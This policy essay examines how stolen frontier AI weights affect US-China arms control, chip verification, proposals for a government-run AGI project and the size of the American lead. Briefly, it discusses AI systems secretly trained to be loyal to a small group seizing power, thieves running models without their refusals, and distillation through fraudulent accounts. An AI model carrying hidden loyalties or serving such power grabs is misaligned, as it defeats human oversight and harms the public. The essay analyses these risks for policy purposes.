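An international agreement should cover stolen models without requiring governments to admit they hold them. No government will admit this, and a clause requiring it would probably end the talks. Negotiators could instead assume that both sides have every model that existed on the day of signing. The limits would then depend on what a model can do and how many chips it uses, regardless of who built it.

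Such limits are harder to draw than a limit on training, because companies make money by running these models for customers. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman to explain why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn military secrets. This is easiest when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian work and takes place apart from it. Katzke and Futerman expect this to hold for superintelligence projects but not for AI in general, which they would therefore leave out of the treaty. By this reasoning, the use of a stolen commercial model would be hard to inspect for, because a data centre that runs it may look like any other.

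### What checks on chips could reveal

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of controls on chips, mostly designed to stop smuggling. Most of them would also help inspectors to find a large secret training run. They would do much less to find a stolen copy:

| Check | What it could reveal or prevent | How a stolen copy could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large undeclared data centre | Run in a small building or a declared data centre |
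| Chip registers, cameras and visits | Missing or smuggled chips | Run on registered chips |
| Chips that report their location | Chips in the wrong country | Run at home |
| Chips that connect only to approved partners | A hidden cluster large enough for training | Run on a few chips |
| Chips that need permission to train | Unapproved retraining | Run without further training |
| Inspection of the software in use | A forbidden model or a forbidden use | Run at a site the inspectors don't know about |

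Signal delays can locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell China from Singapore but not one Chinese data centre from another. Separating training from ordinary use is also harder than it sounds, because in much recent training a model spends most of its time producing answers for another program to grade, and the chips then do much the same work as they do for a customer.

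Software inspection is the only check in the table that examines the model itself. A data centre could calculate a short fingerprint from the weights on its chips and compare it with a list of permitted models, and the chips would run nothing else. A list of forbidden models would be useless, because a thief could change the fingerprint by changing one number in the file. Inspectors would still want to know what a permitted model was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read the code and commands on site and report only whether the site complied, so that no foreign official would see any secrets. They call this speculative, and each government would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspecting system.

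Hidden chips matter more for running copies of a stolen model than for training a new one. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them, which leaves 10,000 missing. A frontier training run that needs 100,000 chips for three months would take about two and a half years on the missing 10,000. But if the stolen model runs on 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, the same 10,000 could run 156 copies at once. The atomic planners of 1946 had the same difficulty accounting for uranium.

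China is also building its own chips, and would have to put similar controls in those and let foreigners test them. Whistleblowers, whom Katzke and Futerman include among their checks, may be a better source of evidence than hardware, because a state that uses a stolen model on any scale needs engineers who know, or can guess, where it came from.

### Whether imperfect checks would be enough

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual objection to a treaty, that neither side could tell whether the other was cheating, would be fatal only in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to cheat whenever it can get away with it. In a trust dilemma, a state cheats only if it fears that the other is cheating, so inspections only have to keep that fear low enough. Katzke and Futerman also think that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, and that trust would grow as each side watched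 the other comply. They see a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

Inspections can verify a limit on training much better than they can verify that nobody has a stolen copy of a model. Suppose American officials initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is cheating. If inspections would catch a secret training project 80 per cent of the time, and they find nothing, the chance that China is complying rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 per cent. If inspections would catch a hidden copy only 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing raises the chance to just 51 per cent. A government that needed to be 67 per cent sure could accept a limit on training, but not a treaty that depended on nobody having a stolen copy.

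A rival that secretly runs today's best model gains far less than one that secretly builds superintelligence, so a government can tolerate more doubt about whether rivals are doing the former. The most practical treaty would therefore put its strictest limits on large training runs, where cheating does the most harm and is easiest to detect. It would limit large-scale running and retraining of existing models as far as inspectors can check them, and rely on patches, backups and the other defences to limit the harm from a few hidden copies.

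This division would fail if training a dangerous new model needed far fewer chips. Katzke and Futerman concede that better methods, or training spread over many small sites, would make control harder. Stolen research could bring that about sooner, and so could a stolen model if it is good enough at AI research. The possibility of a stolen model doing this is the best reason to limit what states do with the models they already have.

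### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not yet about anything like this. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, they held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, under the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the governments announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was to take place by November.

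Neither government said what would count as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the November round, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) wanted deadlines for such reports and consequences for a government that failed to make them.

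Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Greek news site To Thema reported that the incident channel was not yet working. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments planned another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

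None of this limits what either country may train or run. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. That may slow China down, and would leave it with fewer chips to run a stolen model. But it also gives China another reason to build chips that American inspectors can't check. The two presidents apparently did not discuss spying. Bessent said they did not talk about the allegations, involving a suspected Chinese spy, that had just led Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

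The leaders' words suggest that they don't yet see the situation as a trust dilemma. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation after the summit, but *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for superintelligence. A president who believes that would rather race while the other country holds back than have both hold back, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

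The incident channel could still help when a third party steals a model. A state won't report its own theft, but neither government wants a criminal gang or a terrorist group to have a model. If a gang stole weights from an American or Chinese company, an early warning would help both governments, and the company's own government would have little to lose by giving it. A clause that counted the theft of weights as an incident would be a modest start, and it wouldn't require either side to inspect the other.

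## The case for a government-run project

Many people who expect China to steal American models don't want to depend on a treaty with Beijing. They want to make the models much harder to steal, which they think only a government can do. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project*, published for the consultancy Gladstone AI, that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. They want the US government to closely protect the most advanced work because they think American companies may otherwise be building the technology for a US rival.

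### What companies lack

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in a series of essays called Situational Awareness. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, within three or four years. He wrote that they guarded their work little better than an ordinary start-up. He also cited an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme on security, China would probably still get the weights if that were its top priority. Reducing the chance to below 10% would take, "more or less, a government project".

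Aschenbrenner favours a government-run project because he thinks a government can provide security that a company can't. It can investigate people's private lives before giving them access to secrets, and imprison them if they leak any. It also knows how other states attack, because its own agencies carry out similar attacks. He wants data centres, including those that only run finished models, to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in shielded rooms, more than one person would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA would repeatedly try to break in to find weaknesses.

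He would protect training methods in the same way, since he thinks stealing them could help China as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger. He believes this is feasible because only a few dozen people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

Aschenbrenner also has a reply to the atomic scientists who said there was no secret to keep. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi made measurements suggesting that graphite could slow the neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction without absorbing too many of them, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. If he is right, withholding one result badly damaged a rival project. But Fermi and Szilard kept that secret before the army took over the bomb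 project, so the example supports secrecy more than it supports government ownership.

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and builders of data centres. They conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that until the laboratories are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws, one that gave access to the company's most valuable weights and another that would have let an employee copy them out unnoticed. He said managers knew of both and left them open for months. Most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has long redactions, so outsiders can't check much of this.

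Both works treat theft as close to certain under present arrangements, but not under all possible ones. Aschenbrenner explicitly denies that it is inevitable. In 2024 he thought China had not yet made AGI its first priority, so American security only had to improve as fast as Chinese spying did. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, argued that year that closed models would not keep AI from China. The case for open release requires theft to be likely whatever anyone spends on security, while a government project is justified only if theft is likely without the government and much less likely with it.

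Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, and nothing in the public record settles whether he was right.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a government project the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission advises Congress and has members from both parties. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) said the commission approved the report unanimously.

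The commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Lovely, who quotes the recommendation in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, considers the evidence for such a race thin. According to MeriTalk, the commission also wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating, which would give it top priority for funding and resources.

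Despite its name, the plan would mostly make the government a very large customer of private companies. Its stated aim is to get AGI first, but paying companies to go faster doesn't by itself make their weights harder to steal. Harris and Harris would secure the research before speeding it up, because without strong security, faster American progress could help China at least as much as the United States.

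### Four forms of government control

The mildest form of government involvement leaves companies in charge and gives them help. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes that intelligence agencies warn developers about foreign operations against them, that security agencies publish voluntary guidance, and that one federal agency take the lead. Companies could ignore the advice, and their existing staff would still have to stop any spies, but the staff might already know the spies' methods.

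A stricter form would let companies keep their models but make them work under classified rules. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary. He would leave low-risk models alone and have the state enforce secrecy for the sensitive parts of medium-risk models. The riskiest models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, and the law would treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A spy would find it harder to bribe an engineer who had passed a government investigation and would risk prison. If the company still sold access to the model, the spy might do better to attack the servers that customers use.

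The government could also merge the leading companies' work into one project. A spy could then no longer pick the company with the weakest defences, but one who got in would find the best methods and models of all the former competitors in one place.

State ownership is a separate question from the number of laboratories, since a government could own several competing laboratories or supervise a single private one. Ownership matters little to an attacker. It matters more for how much a laboratory will spend on security, because a state can pay for protections that no customer wants and accept the delay they cause.

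Even Harris and Harris do not propose full state ownership. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, some of them in government, thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day. Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy supervise the project, including its security, control of the AI and chain of command, while the companies do the building. The project would also need private investors, and would have to share profits with them, because large cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

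Aschenbrenner is vaguer about the form a government project would take. *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up can handle superintelligence. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as saying that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast. It argues that most military technologies don't resemble the atomic bomb in the relevant way, and asks which difficult step the United States could stop China from reproducing.

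The expert whom Aschenbrenner cites compared a government project with a purely private effort, but not with Arnold's option, private companies under government rules. The choice between a government project and Arnold's option may matter most. Suppose the chance of theft is 40 per cent now and a theft would cause a loss of 40, as in the earlier examples. A government project that lowers the chance to 9 per cent reduces the expected loss by 12.4. If classified rules alone would lower the chance to 15 per cent, they reduce the expected loss by 10, and the full project adds only 2.4. If the rules would lower it only to 30 per cent, the project adds 8.4. This added reduction has to outweigh the other drawbacks of putting the work under one authority.

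Strict security also slows research. Aschenbrenner answers that America would do better to keep its lead at 90 per cent of its present speed than to run at full speed and have everything stolen. That is true if the alternative is losing everything, but a 10 per cent slowdown can reduce the growth of a lead by much more than 10 per cent. If American developers make 12 months' worth of progress in a year and Chinese developers make 10 without stealing anything, the American lead grows by two months. With a 10 per cent slowdown, the Americans make 10.8 months' worth of progress and their lead grows by only 0.8 months.

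### Governments lose secrets too

Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record is imperfect. His list of what spies have achieved includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Such files describe people's relatives, debts and travels, which could help a foreign intelligence service recruit them. The list also includes a break-in at an atomic weapons programme that kept its network isolated, so the isolation he recommends can fail too. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from the original Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union despite its guards and censors.

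These failures are a reason to doubt that moving the work into government would solve the problem. They don't show that companies would do better, since a government that loses some secrets may still lose fewer than a company whose staff, according to Aschenbrenner, discuss theirs at parties.

The advocates' own evidence also counts against the claim that government is good at vetting. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for Top Secret clearances is too slow and misses a lot of available information. One expert said that a criminal record in one county may go unnoticed once the person moves to another. Harris and Harris think private background checks could be faster and better. On their account, companies lack the legal authority to hire and dismiss people based on the results, but an executive order could give them that authority without a national project.

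Vetting would also exclude some of the project's best people. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad and that many are Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris say the Chinese state puts pressure on these nationals through relatives in China, but they accept that excluding them would weaken the research. They suggest expanding a scheme that lets US national laboratories hire foreigners but limit their access. A researcher who failed the new checks would still know what he had learned before them, and might well take a job elsewhere.

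Putting the government in charge would also leave the same equipment in place. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. An attacker who controls one has privileged access to the server. Harris and Harris expect it to take years to move such supply chains to America or its allies. They also report that several teams have studied whether an existing data centre could be made secure enough, and that the preliminary answer is no. A project founded in a hurry would therefore have to wait for new data centres or start in the kind that companies use now.

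### One target or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how merging the West's AGI projects would affect security. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and closer ties to government experts. But it would attract more determined attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it might have more staff and buildings to protect.

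Whether merging companies into one project makes theft less likely depends on how secure the project and the separate companies would be. Suppose three companies each have an independent 40 per cent chance of losing their weights to China. The chance that China gets at least one model is then 78 per cent. One merged project would be safer than that even if harder attacks raised its own risk from 40 to 60 per cent. But if the government could instead help each company cut its risk to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would be 27 per cent, and the merged project would be safer only if its risk were lower than that.

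The risks are probably not independent, because the companies use many of the same chips and much of the same software. If one flaw exposed all three companies, the combined risk would be closer to 40 per cent than to 78, and merging them would reduce it by much less.

Forethought sees no reason why the government couldn't secure several projects, though it notes that its authors aren't security experts. It thinks merging them is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-secured project and would have a stronger motive to attack a merged one.

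A single site is also easier to disable. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. One of the operators described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion facility. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Cheap additions would block the simplest versions of that attack, but the group found other weaknesses.

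Sabotage can lead to theft. If an enemy destroys the only secure data centre, the project must either stop or move its weights to one where they are easier to steal. Harris and Harris conclude that a country in a race can't protect weights from theft without also protecting the building from destruction. They want the site far from cities, partly so that fewer people would be hurt in an attack. A second secure site would reduce the risk of sabotage leading to theft, but it would cost more and give spies another target.

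### Who would watch the project

Forethought worries most about the power a single project would hold. Competing companies have the knowledge to notice each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their models, which gives other people access to the technology. With one project, both safeguards would depend on rules that its leaders could later change. The project would also be closer to the president than competing companies could be. Forethought fears that a small group might use the project to seize power, perhaps with AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to them.

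Classification would make this harder to detect. METR was at least able to publish findings after working inside Anthropic. A government inspector with clearance might see more, but the public would learn much less.

Aschenbrenner trusts the existing system, and Dubach quotes his remark that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". Harris and Harris are more worried, though they point out that private development could also leave one or two executives in control of the most advanced systems. They propose that a national project have overseers who talk to researchers directly, staff with a legal duty to report problems, and the power to halt development after a serious breach. They also say that nobody should be allowed to question a highly persuasive model alone, and they ask how many people should have to approve a major decision.

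Advocates of a government-run project concede that no one has experience designing such oversight, and that security requires the group in charge to be small. A small group makes oversight harder, because fewer people know what the project is doing and can object to it. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and the advocates don't yet have a convincing answer.

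Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses that it is very unsure. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate, or who thinks several companies can't be secured, could reasonably conclude the opposite. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One compromise would limit the central project to pretraining and safety tests, and require it to share access to its near-best models with several companies that would adapt and sell them.

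### How China might respond

Everyone Harris and Harris asked thought a national project would be impossible to hide, as do Katzke and Futerman. Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American project. Forethought expects much the same, and adds that a government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down when safety required it.

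Harris and Harris reply that China is already doing most of this. They cite a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, worth about $137 billion at market exchange rates or $275 billion after allowing for lower prices in China, and say it isn't clear that Beijing could be much more committed. But they also warn that a project would "invite adversaries like China to accelerate", which suggests that China could do more. It probably could, since even the larger figure is less than American cloud companies expected to spend in 2025 alone.

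Harris and Harris are more convincing about the present danger. A private company close to superintelligence would alarm Beijing too, and some former NSA officers told them that if nothing changes, China will most likely steal the weights and then sabotage the company's training. A government project would still add a danger, because Harris and Harris want it to include offensive operations against Chinese AI from the first day. China would then be responding to actual attacks as well as to the prospect of falling behind.

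Forethought has since explored a project run jointly by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). A joint project would spread power more widely, but it would also give spies more governments to infiltrate, unless the partners kept the weights in one place under common rules.

### What Washington had done by late 2026

In late 2026 US policy was still much closer to government help than to a government project. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might well find weaknesses in how a company guards its weights, but nobody has the power under its terms to make the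 company fix them.

Gizmodo reported that in October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". This could help security, because Clayton already oversees the agencies that watch foreign spies. But the appointment did not take any laboratory out of private hands, and Anthropic moved in the other direction in November by listing its shares on the stock market.

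The government had used much stronger powers in June, though for a different purpose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

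The reported reason for the directive was the models' hacking ability. It controlled who could use the models, but a licensing rule doesn't stop spies from stealing the weights. The directive also showed that Washington can make a private company stop offering a model within days, without owning the company. That weakens one argument for nationalisation and gives allied governments a reason to worry about a project that Washington would control completely.

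The companies have begun to hire people with the expertise that advocates say only governments have. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence to look for risks among its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises it. Meta keeps its superintelligence researchers in a building that other employees can't enter.

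Some of this answers Aschenbrenner's complaint that companies don't understand how states attack. It may also help against the false job applicants that Anthropic described in a filing before its listing. But former officers no longer have their old agencies' powers. A company can dismiss an engineer it suspects of spying, but it can't tap his phone, prosecute him or retaliate against the government that recruited him.

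## Whether a stolen copy erases the leader's advantage

Harris and Harris think the United States has no lead until its laboratories are secure, while Amodei counts on a lead over China of six to 12 months. Who is right depends partly on what "lead" means. If it means having the best model, a single theft can end it, but a rival that steals a model may still be unable to make the next one.

### What the thief has on the first day

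Besides running the model without its refusals, a thief can use it to train his own models. Someone who distils a model through ordinary accounts may lose those accounts at any time, and the leading American developers now hide their models' full reasoning. With the weights, the thief can ask as many questions as his chips can handle and read all of the reasoning. He can also record the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the chosen token alone. And he can have the stolen model grade his own models' attempts. DeepSeek has already used Claude as a grader, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

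The stolen model can also help with AI research, most of which is software work. How much it helps depends on which models the thief could already use. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 rates the Chinese model Kimi K3 as equal to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make chips run faster. A Chinese laboratory wouldn't need to steal a model to get that help.

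Stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief more chips or the developer's training methods. The weights reveal the architecture but very little about how the developer prepared its data or which ideas it tried and dropped. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. The thief gets what those experiments produced but no record of them, so he may have to repeat many of them to build a successor. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, however, the thief might get it to repeat some of their contents.

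A thief also lacks the staff who built the model, and their know-how. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, compares this know-how to that of the engineers who keep the most advanced chip-making machines running, which is hard to do even with stolen designs. He warns that companies are now writing such knowledge down for AI agents to use, so spies can copy more of it.

### A 12-month lead, worked through

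Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead of a rival and both advance at the same speed. The rival then steals the leader's newest model, and the gap falls to zero that day.

If the rival can run the copy but can't improve it, the gap grows by a month every month. After a year, the rival's own models reach the level of the stolen one and the gap is back to 12 months. If the rival can improve the copy at half the leader's speed, the gap takes two years to recover. A third possibility is that the rival can't improve the copy but steals a new one every six months:

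| Months after the first theft | Gap if the rival can't improve the copy | Gap if it improves the copy at half speed | Gap if it steals again every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 6, then 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 6, then 0 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 6, then 0 |

Half speed is only a guess, but there is reason to expect the rival to slow down once it catches up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind another, because they can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work and buy the same training data for less a few months later. A thief that has caught up with the leader has fewer results to copy. It could steal again to get newer ones, but a developer that discovers one theft will try hard to prevent the next.

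The table compares only the quality of each side's best model. Suppose the leader has the chips to run 160,000 copies at once and the rival has a sixteenth of its computing power. If the rival's chips are as efficient and it uses the same share of them to run the model, it can run about 10,000 copies. On the day of the theft, the leader can do 16 times as much work with the same model. But 10,000 copies are enough for some purposes. With a dozen assigned to each target, they could attack more than 800 networks at once.

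### If the stolen model speeds up research

The result changes if the model is good enough to speed up AI research. Let one unit of progress be what the leader achieved in a month before the model began to help, and suppose the rival would manage half a unit from the same starting point. Both sides have the same model on the day of the theft. If the model can triple the speed of research, the outcome after a year depends on who uses it and how many copies they can run:

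| Effect of the model on research | Leader's progress per month | Rival's progress per month | Leader's advantage after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Triples both sides' speed | 3 | 1.5 | 18 |
| Triples the leader's speed but adds only half to the rival's, which runs fewer copies | 3 | 0.75 | 27 |
| Triples the rival's speed, while the leader doesn't use it for research | 1 | 1.5 | −6 |

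When both sides research three times as fast, the leader's 18-unit advantage amounts to only six months of work at its new speed. The rival is no further behind in time than if the model had been useless for research, but the gap in ability between their models is much larger. If having fewer copies slows the rival, it ends up nine months behind.

The thief gains most when the model isn't being used for the developer's own research, perhaps because the developer isn't yet sure it is safe. The thief then overtakes the developer by using the stolen copy for research.

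*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, makes such a theft central to its plot. Because it is fiction, its assumptions are worth examining, but it is not evidence that the events are likely. In the story, China starts with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is about six months behind the leader. Chinese spies have to choose between stealing an early model and waiting for a better one, because the first theft may lead to security that blocks the second. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed at which the leader improves its algorithms. By then the Chinese government is gathering the country's chips at one site. By October China's project is about two months behind.

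The theft matters this much only if Agent-2 is good at research as well as programming, China has engineers who can put it to work quickly, and China can pool chips that belong to competing companies. If Agent-2 hardly sped up research, the theft would give China a model that was good for a few months and then increasingly outdated. The scenario's starting figures are close to estimates for late 2026, but that does little to support its later events.

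### How far ahead the United States is

The most widely quoted estimate of how far Chinese models are behind comes from Epoch AI, which found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Just Security gives the seven-month figure, and ChinaTalk uses it as a starting point. However, an average over several years can hide a recent change.

For mid-2026, scaling01 estimated the gap in two ways. On Epoch's combined index, Kimi K3 matched American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months before it. The second estimate was a projection that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would each need nearly nine months from Claude Mythos Preview's announcement in April to match it. The projection is the better guide to the value of a theft because it estimates how long the thief would otherwise wait for that model, though it is less certain, since it relies on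 preliminary scores and assumes that past trends continue. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at three to six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap may widen to nine months, because the US has restricted renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made distillation harder.

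Most of these figures compare models by their public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often delay releasing their best models.

### Sixteen to one, or seven, or five

Estimates of the US lead over China in AI computing power depend on what is compared. 80,000 Hours writes that the US has roughly 16 times as much as China. ChinaTalk attributes that figure to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and describes it as a comparison between the top US and Chinese laboratories that includes chips the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Comparisons between the two countries give smaller ratios. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Just Security cites an October 2025 analysis by the Federal Reserve, the US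 central bank, that put the US share of high-end capacity at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent.

| What is compared | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories, including chips rented abroad | 16 to 1 | IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk |
| Where AI computing power has gone since 2022 | About 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| High-end AI computing capacity, October 2025 | About 5 to 1 | Federal Reserve, as reported by Just Security |

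If a company steals the model, the ratio between laboratories matters most. A government could instead run the stolen model on chips taken from many companies, as China does in *AI 2027*. China would still be short of computing power. Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn it into computing power.

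### Narrowing the lead without a break-in

A rival can also catch up by questioning a model it cannot steal. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

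Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory accepts distillation as a legitimate technique in itself. The advisory objects to how the companies got access. In an earlier campaign that Anthropic disclosed, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and hid its questions among unrelated traffic. Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice when US officials raised it in July, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

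IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds 3.25 months. Distillation then helps China as much as two doublings, or four times as many chips, the same equivalent that 80,000 Hours gives.

That estimate depends heavily on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into smaller ones. Epoch AI independently guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by "several times" but doesn't eliminate it. The gain also varies by skill. In the R1 experiments, the distilled models caught up much more on a mathematics test than on hard science questions.

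Stealing a model gives a rival more than distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation mostly gives a model a good starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a program can check and learns from its successes. A company that distils still has to pay for that stage, while a thief gets a model that has already been through it. The thief can also continue the training if he has suitable tasks and enough chips.

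ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap, and would make it hard to pull ahead. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington. Stealing weights copies a model faster and more completely than distillation does, but the same objection applies, because the weights contain only what the leader has already done.

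American developers are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around the measures. If the measures last, they will make a stolen copy more valuable to Chinese companies, which could no longer use distillation to learn from American models. Better protection against distillation is therefore a reason to spend more on guarding the weights.

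### What China would want from a theft

Lohn told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 that China has mixed incentives to steal American AI. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable model at almost any cost, while China wants the widest use of cheap models that are good enough. Beijing blocks American AI services from entering China and has discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips Washington allows them. A government that wants to do without foreign technology may hesitate to depend on a stolen model.

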